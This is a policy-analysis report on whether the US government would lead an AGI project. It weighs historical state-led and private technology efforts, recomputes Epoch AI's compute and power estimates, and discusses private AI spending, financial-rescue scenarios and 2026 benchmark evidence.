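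Other governments had access to much of the same physics and did less with it. Britain had the best plan but lacked the resources to carry it out while fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to join the American project. Germany considered a crash program and decided against it. Japan's effort lost priority as supplies ran short, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. The American project needed evidence that a bomb was feasible, but the United States also had money to spare and oceans on both sides to protect it from attack.

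### Apollo and a rival's success

NASA had plans for a lunar program by 1960, and engineers thought a landing was possible, but that was not enough for the US government to commit to one. President Eisenhower was unwilling to pay for the program, and in March 1961 President Kennedy put off a decision on the Apollo spacecraft.

On April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the earth. Eight days later, just after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, President Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The rocket designer Wernher von Braun recommended a crewed moon landing, reasoning that it would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so their lead would count for less. Kennedy asked Congress for the landing on May 25, when only one American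 had been to space, on a 15-minute flight.

The feasibility of a moon landing had changed little between March and May. A rival's public success changed the politics, and officials then looked for a goal distant enough for the United States to catch up. This suggests that a Chinese lead in AI could do more to prompt a federal project than any result from an American lab, since an American breakthrough would show that the companies were winning.

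### Strategic Computing and a premature attempt

The closest precedent in subject matter is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA began in 1983 to try to build intelligent machines. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the plan as a pyramid. The bottom layer was facilities for designing and making chips. Better chips would allow faster computers, which would run better AI software, and the top layer would be machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. DARPA meant to advance every layer at once and connect them.

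The program produced some useful technology but never the intelligent machines. DARPA eventually dropped the weaker parts and continued the rest as "high performance computing".

DARPA started too early partly because of how it got the money. Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, saw a technical opportunity and thought it was foolish to promise particular applications in advance. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to make such promises, and he sold the program to Washington, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The military applications in the paper's title were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders run battles.

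Japan's government also helped by starting a "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* recounts that project and how a 1983 book about the Japanese challenge became a must-read in Congress. Roland and Shiman also cite President Reagan's military buildup as a cause. Congress therefore heard about machine intelligence from people who needed a budget, when it was already anxious about a foreign rival. The same conditions exist today, so a federal AGI project could start for reasons that have little to do with whether AGI is close.

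*Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen's review of the book, points out that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while DARPA spent heavily on AI. The comparison is a little unfair to governments, because Berners-Lee worked at CERN, a physics laboratory that European governments fund, and the web ran on the internet, which grew out of an earlier DARPA project. But the comparison does show how poorly officials can predict which part of a field is about to grow rapidly.

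One failure is also weak evidence about later attempts. Levin and Maas point out that if nine out of ten national sprints toward AGI started too early and the tenth succeeded, the possibility would still have been worth taking seriously. DARPA's program cost a tiny fraction of what Apollo did, so we can learn from it how a government acts on a hunch, but not how it would act if it were convinced.

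### The human genome and a private challenger

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health led it in the United States and expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. In 1987, the biologist Walter Gilbert had tried to start a company to do the same work but could not raise the money.

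By 1998 faster machines had made sequencing cheaper. Craig Venter, a former National Institutes of Health scientist, announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for about a tenth of the public project's budget. The company planned to sell access to its database. Celera would break the whole genome into small fragments, read them all and use computers to put them back in order, while the public project mapped larger pieces first.

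The governments involved did not take over Celera or try to stop it. The public project moved up its deadlines and concentrated its money on the largest sequencing centers. In June 2000 the two sides announced their draft genomes together at the White House, effectively a negotiated tie. The public project published a finished sequence in 2003. Its policy of releasing data within a day made it hard for Celera to charge for similar data, and the company soon turned to developing drugs.

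Celera, a small, well-funded company, caught up with an international public project within about two years, partly because it could download the project's data and combine it with its own. A federal AGI project starting today would also be a late entrant, but the companies it would be chasing keep their best methods secret. Unless the government made them share those methods, the federal project would start far behind.

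### Operation Warp Speed and private builders

The federal government started Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get Covid vaccines made as fast as possible. Moderna had designed its vaccine with government scientists in January, within days of Chinese researchers publishing the virus's genome, and begun testing it on people in March. Officials already knew that a vaccine was conceivable. They acted because the pandemic was an emergency and companies would normally wait for trial results before paying for factories.

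The program removed that financial risk. It committed more than $10 billion to several vaccines at once, knowing that some would probably fail, and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which ones worked. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development alone. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if regulators authorized its vaccine. Both vaccines were in use by the end of December. The Army helped with logistics, and officials used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers priority for supplies.

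On this report's scale of involvement, the government was a funder and a customer, with some of the powers of a director. It chose which vaccines to back and decided how to divide the early doses among the states. But the companies designed the products (Moderna with federal help), ran the factories and kept most of the patents. The government had an emergency, plenty of money and wide powers it could have claimed, yet it left development and production to firms that knew how to do them. AGI is similar in one important way, because companies already have the expertise.

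### Military value without a government project

Critics of Aschenbrenner's prediction have asked why nobody ran a Manhattan Project for electricity. Electricity also spread rapidly and became essential to military power, since every tank and missile depends on it. Steel and computing did the same, and in all three cases the US government has mostly bought what private industry made.

These critics' explanation is that a country can keep a military advantage without controlling the whole supply chain. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a foreign country that has both still can't build one without the blueprints and the engineers. The government can therefore leave the early stages of production open and keep the last few secret. If AGI is a general input like electricity, which the military combines with its own data and tools, officials could guard the data and tools and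 leave the models to companies. If AGI is more like a finished weapon that can do anything its owner asks, officials would have a much stronger reason to take it over.

As evidence for the first possibility, the critics point to scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and a way to work through a task. In a 2024 test of practical software engineering, GPT-4 solved about 2 percent of the problems, while Devin, an agent that a startup had built with scaffolding, solved between 14 and 23 percent. This suggested that much of the value came from the last stage. But small teams can build good scaffolding in months, and developers now sell agents with much of it included. A model's weights also differ from a power station because a spy can copy them. A rival with the weights and enough chips would have most of what made the original valuable. The electricity comparison is therefore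 strong evidence about who builds a general technology, but weaker evidence about whether open production is safe.

The answer also depends on the country. Britain and France nationalized their electricity industries in the 1940s. American utilities stayed mostly private, but state regulators set their prices, and the federal government built large dams and power systems. Computing and the internet relied heavily on Pentagon money in their early years. Washington was more than a customer for those technologies, but it did not lead the industries that grew out of them.

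### What separates the state-led cases

| Case | Private market at the start? | Well-defined goal? | Rival? | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | No | Yes, from 1941 | Germany, officials believed | Government, using contractors |
| Apollo | No | Yes | Soviet Union | Government, using contractors |
| Strategic Computing | Yes, for computers and some AI software | No | Japan | DARPA led its program but not the industry |
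| Human genome | Very little in 1990 | Yes | Celera, from 1998 | Governments, then a near tie |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes | The virus, more than any country | Companies, with federal money and coordination |
| Electricity in the US | Yes | No | None at the start | Companies, under regulation |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Yes, a very large one | Partly | China | Companies so far |

The private market column matches the last column best. Nobody could sell an atomic bomb or a moon landing to the public, so a government that wanted one had to organize the work. Where customers existed, companies had already hired the experts and built the equipment, so the government could get the work done faster by paying them than by replacing them.

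Rivals seem to affect how urgently a government acts more than they affect who does the work. Fear of Germany and fear of the Soviet Union each preceded a government-led project, but fear of Japan led only to a research program. A well-defined goal seems to help a project succeed, whoever runs it. Everyone at the New Mexico test could tell that the bomb worked, and vaccine trials had agreed measures of success. Strategic Computing had no such test for machine intelligence, and there is still no test for AGI that everybody accepts.

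If AGI follows this pattern, companies will build it, and the government will be a funder, a customer and an overseer. But the pattern is weak evidence because it rests on only five past cases, excluding Strategic Computing, where the leader is debatable. A feature that is unrelated to who leads, and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, has a 1 in 16 chance, or 2 × (1/2)⁵, of dividing the five cases exactly as leadership does, in either direction. With three independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 18 percent. With ten, which anyone who knows the history could think of, it is about 48 percent.

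The cases are also famous, partly because most of them worked. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* mentions one that did not, the Superconducting Super Collider, a federal physics project with no private market. Congress canceled it in 1993, when its estimated cost had risen to $12 billion. Even when the lack of a market leaves a project to the government, the government may not finish it.

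Radio shows that a private market does not always prevent a government takeover in wartime. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the Navy took over the country's commercial radio stations, although private companies had built the industry. The Navy wanted to keep control after the war, but Congress refused, and the owners had their stations back by 1920. The existing private market may have helped them regain control.

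### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Rebecca Gibbons writes in War on the Rocks that, of dozens of comparisons, the one with nuclear weapons has become the standard way of talking about AI. It is also common in research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, on subjects ranging from arms races to domestic safety rules. It responds to critics by arguing that an analogy can inform policy even when the two technologies differ a great deal. This is reasonable for someone designing an inspection system, who can borrow the parts that fit. But a prediction that the government will take charge needs a closer match, because it depends on the causes being similar.

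Martin and Halina, who study the history and philosophy of science, listed five differences around 2019:

- **The science.** Physicists had worked out the main principles before the Manhattan Project began, but nobody understands the principles of intelligence.
- **The goal.** Building a bomb was a hard but clear engineering problem, whereas researchers do not agree on how to recognize AGI.
- **The experts.** Refugees from Europe and American physicists were in one country and mostly willing to work for one military project. AI researchers are spread among competing companies.
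- **The money.** The project cost about $30 billion in the dollars of their time, and no government was spending anything close to that on a single AI project.
- **The urgency.** The scientists were afraid that Hitler would get the bomb first, and no fear about AI was comparable.

Levin and Maas replied in 2020 that such differences "need not remain true forever", and some have already shrunk. Companies now spend far more than $30 billion a year on AI. Many of the people building it say that it could threaten human survival, though this fear has led them to ask for slower development. AI developers have also made enormous progress by training larger models without an agreed theory of intelligence, whereas the point about science depended on engineers needing a theory first. The bomb was also less settled in advance than the list implies. In 1944, two years into the project, scientists at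 Los Alamos had to abandon their first design for a plutonium bomb and reorganize the laboratory around another.

The difference in expertise has grown, however, and the money has come from investors. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) argues that it is too late for governments to monopolize AI because the leading developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all private. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls AI development and the atomic project "polar opposites" because the US government initiated and oversaw the latter. That exaggerates the government's role at the start, when universities did the research and refugee scientists had to persuade Washington to take an interest. By 1942, though, the government was paying for nearly everything, and no company had a competing bomb program to protect.

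Financial markets are another obstacle. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A sudden halt to AI investment could cause one now, which gives officials a reason to avoid anything that might frighten investors, including seizing the leading companies. This is a weaker argument against a negotiated project, which could sustain investment and might even reassure shareholders with a government guarantee.

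Gibbons asks who decides how to use the technology. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, while the heads of a few companies decide when to release powerful AI models. Unlike the harm from a nuclear launch, the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it. In both cases, she considers it dangerous for one person to have so much power. Her comparison also shows that the government is far from meeting one part of the test for leadership, control over access to the result.

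Martin and Halina think the analogy does hold for control, because the people who build a technology may have little say over how others use it. In June 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it in combat. An official committee rejected the idea within weeks, and the Army dropped two bombs on Japanese cities in August. The scientists could not withhold the weapons because the government owned them. An AI company that holds its own weights and chips could at least refuse and make officials use legal force.

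## How much could the government commit, and does its money still matter?

The bomb and the moon landing are also the usual measure of how much a determined government will spend on a technology. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, puts peak annual spending at 0.4 percent of US GDP for the Manhattan Project and about 0.8 percent for NASA during Apollo. Those shares equaled about $122 billion and $244 billion in July 2025, when the essay was written, and equal roughly $130 billion and $260 billion at the end of 2026, with GDP somewhere above $32 trillion.

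In 2020, Levin and Maas gave 0.4 percent for both programs, which came to about $80 billion a year. Six years of growth and inflation explain part of the difference. The rest is because 0.8 percent covers all of NASA, including planetary probes and aeronautics research. At its peak, Apollo took roughly half of NASA's budget, so 0.4 percent is about right for the moon program alone.

The government could spend more than either share. The first Covid appropriations were a share of GDP that would be over $3 trillion today. But the government would have to borrow the money. The Business Times' *Bessent’s bond manoeuvres giving global debasement trade new life* reported in August 2026 that the federal deficit was nearly $2 trillion, and that borrowing by AI companies was adding to the pressure on long-term interest rates. An AGI project on the scale of NASA's peak would increase that deficit by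 about 13 percent. If the government believed it was in a race, it could borrow that much, but it would be competing for lenders with the companies it wanted to overtake.

### Companies already spend more

Levin and Maas's premise that companies could not afford such a project was reasonable in 2020. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing to train GPT-3, its best model at the time.

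Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet about $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta about $150 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The total of $745 billion is more than nine times Levin and Maas's budget and, as a share of GDP, nearly three times NASA's peak. The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027.

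| Spending | Dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share, at 2026 GDP | About $130 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak share, at 2026 GDP | About $260 billion | 0.8% |
| AI-related computing infrastructure in the US, early 2026 | About $260 billion | 0.8% |
| Capital spending of the four companies, 2026 | About $745 billion | 2.3% |
| OpenAI's planned spending on compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.15% |

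The $745 billion includes a great deal besides AGI work. The companies spend it around the world, and some of it pays for things like Amazon's warehouses. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most of his company's share would go toward AI. Tens of billions of dollars might therefore go to other things.

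*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), also for Epoch AI, gives a narrower estimate. Investment in all computing infrastructure in the United States reached about 1.5 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 0.7 percent in 2015 to 2022. The AI-related part was about 0.8 percent, the same as NASA at its peak. To get that figure, Epoch AI adds up data center construction, networking equipment and company spending on computers above the earlier trend. The method is approximate because ordinary firms that replace their office computers early also push spending above the trend.

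Even AI chips are mostly used for things other than training new models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent. Meta uses its chips to choose what people see on Instagram, and about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The frontier developers also use much of their share to answer customers' questions.

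OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. This is less than half of what the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would be worth today. The American AI industry as a whole is spending on the scale of the Apollo program, but no single AGI project has yet matched the Manhattan Project.

### Anthropic's share sale

The clearest test of what private investors will pay for came on November 18, when Anthropic priced its first public offering. The offering raised $107.3 billion, more than any before it, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That includes $26 billion from a private sale to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. About $2 billion went to the founders for shares they sold. The company still raised more in one deal than Levin and Maas expected a state to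 spend in a year.

Anthropic went public in a bad market. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers cut their estimates of the company's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology stocks fell sharply on November 5. Two weeks later, Anthropic sold its shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion.

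Anthropic can spend the money on salaries, acquisitions and ordinary expenses as well as compute, but it has already promised most of it. Its filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that is due within a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. At that rate, the proceeds would cover about 18 months of payments. Anthropic can also pay from its revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter.

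Levin and Maas were therefore wrong about what companies could afford, at least by 2026. But they also measured a sprint as 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. If the baseline is OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget, a sprint would now cost between $500 billion and $5 trillion a year, or 1.5 to 15 percent of GDP. No company can yet afford the upper end. But a government that committed NASA's peak share of GDP would have only about five times OpenAI's compute budget, too little for a sprint by this measure.

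### Epoch AI's national project, line by line

Berg and Ho estimated how much computing a national project could buy. They assumed that the US government would start the project and pool the private sector's AI resources, that investment in compute would match the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program as a share of GDP, and that political support would be ample. They were not predicting that this would happen.

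They start with $244 billion a year for three years and end with the number of arithmetic operations in a 100-day training run:

| Step | Running result |
|---|---|
| Annual budget | $244 billion |
| Keep 80 percent for hardware | $195 billion |
| Buy for three years, with 30 percent more computing per dollar each year (1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99) | Equal to $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Multiply by 22 billion operations per second for each dollar | 1.7 × 10²² operations per second |
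| Run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations |
| Allow for chips doing 40 percent of their maximum arithmetic | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Double the speed by using less precise numbers | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |

The last step works because a chip can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and developers have learned to train models with 8-bit numbers.

Berg and Ho then estimate the same thing from the supply of chips. They start with the AI hardware already in the United States, worth about $99 billion, and add about $230 billion a year, a figure projected from Nvidia's sales. This gives the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

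That figure looks too high. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. With the 40 percent utilization and the doubling from the first method, 27 million of them would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. This is close to Berg and Ho's headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹, so the main conclusion still holds. A training run of that size would be about 500 times larger than Grok 3's, the largest they knew of, and nearly 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

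The most doubtful assumption is the timing. The money would arrive over three years, but the training run would have to happen by the end of 2027, and developers usually need a series of smaller trial runs before scaling up that much. Nobody started the project in 2025. If Congress funded one in January 2027, three years of purchases would end in late 2029, and only pooling chips that companies already own could make the run possible much sooner.

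### The power figure is too low

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. They start with a server of eight H100s, which draws 10,200 watts, and assume that later chips do the same work with less energy. They then add 10 percent for cooling and other overhead and multiply by the 40 percent utilization rate.

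The last step is a mistake, or at least very optimistic. Utilization here means the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic that it performs during training. A chip at 40 percent utilization draws much more than 40 percent of its rated power, because fetching data from memory and exchanging results with other chips also take power.

Without that step, the answer is 7.4 ÷ 0.4, or 18.5 GW, which is the power the project would need if every chip ran at its rated maximum. If the chips averaged 80 percent of the maximum, it would need about 14.8 GW.

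The correction changes how easily the government could power one giant site. Berg and Ho note that companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation in 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. They also consider expanding data center sites in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, by requisitioning electricity from nearby power plants. A 7.4 GW site would take a little over 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's. An 18.5 GW site would take about 10 percent of Texas's capacity or 29 percent of Pennsylvania's, and any governor would object to losing 29 percent.

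Money is still not the obstacle. Berg and Ho estimate that installing 7.4 GW of gas power would cost about $8 billion. At that rate, 18.5 GW would cost about $20 billion, a small part of one year's budget. Getting turbines, transmission lines and permits in time is harder. Berg and Ho acknowledge that the project could also spread its training run over several sites, so no single state would have to supply all the power.

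### How far away that is in late 2026

No data center comes close to the imagined project in power capacity. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, has 946 MW. Without the overhead included in its 18.5 GW, the project would need about 16 times as much power as New Carlisle's hardware.

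Colossus 2 is the largest site by computing capacity, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. The national project would have about 25 times as many. Epoch AI expects the largest single site by the end of 2027 to have 3.5 million, about an eighth of the project's total.

Training runs are harder to compare because developers no longer publish their size. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, a run using all of Colossus 2 for 100 days would perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations. If training runs continued to grow four to five times a year after Grok 3, as they had before, the largest at the end of 2026 would use 5 to 7 × 10²⁷. Both figures are estimates, but they are close enough to suggest that the project's run would be 25 to 40 times larger than the biggest of late 2026.

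Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers worldwide had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and it expected the total to roughly triple again in 2026, to about 60 million. Perhaps 40 million of those would be in the United States, which is more than the 27 million the project needs, a year before Berg and Ho's deadline. But dozens of owners hold these chips at hundreds of sites, and most are being used to serve customers.

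### What a state can add when money is not scarce

The most valuable thing the government could do is pool American compute in one project. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest private developer has. Training runs have been growing by about the same factor each year, so pooling would bring forward the next generation of models by roughly a year. After this one-time gain, the project's compute could grow only as fast as chipmakers produced more chips.

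The gain from pooling compute may also shrink as the companies consolidate. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than everyone else, which would give them about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. If two equal companies held nearly all the compute, a merger would only double what each had. The case for pooling is therefore strongest now, when the government is least convinced that it needs a project.

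Pooling would also take chips that are already in use. Diverting most of them to one training run for 100 days would interrupt services that businesses, hospitals and federal agencies depend on. The government could take a smaller share, but that would reduce its advantage.

Priority for scarce parts might help a national project without adding much to the country's overall progress. A Federal Reserve (2026) note identifies high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly enough to keep them working, as a growing constraint on larger models. Washington can demand priority from American suppliers, but it has less power over Samsung and SK Hynix, the two Korean companies that make most of this memory. And if memory factories are already running at capacity, giving more chips to the government leaves fewer for companies like OpenAI and Google.

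Prices suggest that the supply of chips is a tighter constraint than money. Epoch AI reports that the hourly cost of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026. Its *AI data centers* page summarizes an August case study of Anthropic that found financing unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If the government spent another $260 billion, it might mostly bid up the price of the same chips.

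Federal authority is better used on power and permits. Berg and Ho note that power plants of more than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build. Local opposition has made federal action more pressing. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI investment fears drive global stock sell-off* reports that investors feared the Democrats' victories in the November 2026 elections would slow data center construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the US capacity expected in 2028. The governor-elect of Texas, a center of the boom, has proposed a moratorium on new permits.

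But the government can help with permits without leading AGI development. According to *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, in which Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer oppose the bill, the Senate passed a large permitting bill in November that would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law. If the bill became law, companies would build faster and keep control of the models they trained.

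A government can also be more patient than shareholders. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow the difference or spend less, and NDTV Profit reports that data center companies have said they may slow down if needed. The Treasury can keep paying for a project through a stock market crash. But government funding can also fall before a project reaches its goal. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before astronauts landed on the moon.

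Levin and Maas's premise could become true again. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, compute growth of four times a year would require capital spending to more than double annually. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach about $4 trillion in 2029, or roughly 12 percent of today's US GDP. Investors might pay that if AI were already producing enormous revenue. Otherwise, only governments could pay it, and they would have to believe AGI was very close.

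### A financial rescue needs no breakthrough

The government could also end up in charge if AI companies ran out of money. To step in, it would only need evidence that their failure would damage the economy, not that AGI was feasible.

The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 made this easier to imagine. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4 percent, and the Financial Times estimated that American stocks lost $3.2 trillion in value that day, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Lenders also grew nervous. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can't Seem to Find Its Footing* reports that bonds from CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI chips, were trading near 72 cents on the dollar in late November, seven months after it issued them.

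Losses could spread because the companies finance one another. A developer promises to rent computing power for years, a cloud company borrows against that promise to buy chips, and the chipmaker may have invested in the developer or guaranteed some of the debt. If the developer earns too little to pay its rent, the cloud company cannot repay its lenders. The chipmaker then loses customers just as it has to cover any debt it guaranteed.

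Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, a conservative case against any rescue, cites International Monetary Fund figures on the size of these arrangements. Fourteen deals since 2023 involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, tied to $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion.

A rescue of the frontier developers does not look imminent. Anthropic sold its shares two weeks after the worst trading day, which would be unlikely if it were about to run out of money. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has an obvious reason to sound calm, told investors in October that he did not expect AI investment to threaten the financial system, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ balonu tartışmasına ABD'den yanıt*. The companies that borrowed to build data centers are weaker and would probably need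 help first.

Politicians of both parties have also promised not to provide it. When an OpenAI executive suggested a possible federal "backstop" for the company's infrastructure commitments in November 2025, White House adviser David Sacks rejected the idea, and Altman said that OpenAI did not want guarantees, according to Semafor's *AI stocks fall on valuation concerns* (2025). Sacks argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed (his post is quoted in Asianet Newsable's *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*). His argument is good if one developer fails, but weak if a credit crisis hits all five together.

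Senior House Democrats have drafted a resolution against giving funds or special regulatory support to companies facing collapse because of an AI crash. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that the resolution would have Congress help harmed Americans instead. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but promises like these are easy to make before a crisis. In September 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue, stocks plunged, and Congress passed a revised version four days later.

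The administration might not wait for Congress. It has already taken stakes in 41 companies without asking lawmakers, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Stakes in large AI companies would cost much more, at least while share prices are high. A 10 percent stake in Nvidia, which President Trump has said he considered, would cost about $375 billion, according to finanzen.at's *Did President Trump Just Give Another Reason to Buy Nvidia Stock?* (2026). That is more than the government would spend in a year at NASA's peak share of GDP, and it would buy a minority vote at a chipmaker. A crash would make shares much cheaper and companies more willing to accept conditions.

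Those conditions would matter more than the number of shares. At Anthropic, a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board. The government could therefore buy half of the ordinary shares on the stock market and still not control the company, but if it were Anthropic's only remaining source of money, it could insist on changing those rules before it paid.

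In 2008 the US government used this kind of leverage unevenly. It took preferred shares in hundreds of banks and left most of their managers in place. It took nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG and replaced its chief executive. Regulators took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and kept it for more than 15 years. A rescue of the AI industry could follow any of these examples, but officials would mostly be trying to protect lenders, pensions and jobs. They could do that most easily by guaranteeing the debts of data center owners and letting the developers carry on.

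Private buyers would also compete with the government. Amazon and Google together own 28.4 percent of Anthropic and would have strong reasons to save it themselves. Any rival with cash would value a developer's researchers and model weights. The government would probably run a frontier developer only if the whole industry were in trouble at once.

Even then, the government would have to want to build AGI. If shares had crashed because investors no longer believed in the technology, officials might share their doubts and cut the training budget first. A rescue is most likely to lead to a government-led project if the companies run out of money while their models are still improving rapidly, for example because a debt crisis has frightened lenders. Officials who had seen the latest models and worried about China would then have a reason to continue the work and the companies' permission to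 take charge.

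## Can the government act before researchers get there?

A president with money and a willing Congress could still act too late. Officials would have to learn that AGI was close and organize a project before the companies finished theirs.

### From universities to companies

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current boom, and published how it worked. Universities have since almost disappeared from the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, using a list Epoch AI selects by hand. Companies produced 87 of them, about 92 percent, while collaborations between companies and universities produced five and academia alone produced one.

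Ownership of computing power has also shifted toward companies. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing power in its dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The real shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines.

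The US government gives academics time on computers they could not afford, mainly through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, put the initial capacity at roughly 5,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2 alone now has more than 200 times as much. The pilot's many AI projects had to share a total of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, around a sixth of what Berg and Ho's figures imply was used to train GPT-4.

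CSET's estimate is old, and most of the capacity came from a supercomputer that was due to retire in October 2024. The resource has since grown to include more than 25 private partners, according to the NSF, the federal science agency that runs it. In September 2026 the agency awarded $35 million over five years for a center to operate it (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). OpenAI planned to spend about $35 million on compute every six hours in 2026, though the NSF award pays for coordination and support, not chips.

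Governments used to learn what was feasible from open academic work. Hahn and Strassmann published their discovery of fission in January 1939, and physicists in several countries repeated the experiment within weeks. Any government with a few good physicists could check the result. Officials today can't check a frontier model this way. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models, and that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models on its list. Even with those details, hardly anyone outside the companies has the chips to repeat their biggest training runs. Officials have to rely on what a company tells them or test a model that the company gives them access to.

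A lack of published research has also become a weaker sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Levin and Maas used similar reasoning in 2020, when they argued that AI research was so open that a secret American or Chinese crash program would at least have started persistent rumors. Companies now keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so a missing paper doesn't necessarily indicate a breakthrough.

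### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

The strongest public evidence that AGI is feasible comes from puzzle tests, mathematics and AI research itself.

ARC-AGI is a series of tests made up of puzzles that people can solve but that a model is unlikely to have memorized. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on the second version, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The third version puts the solver in small interactive environments where it has to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when this version came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on the second version and 100 percent on the third, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

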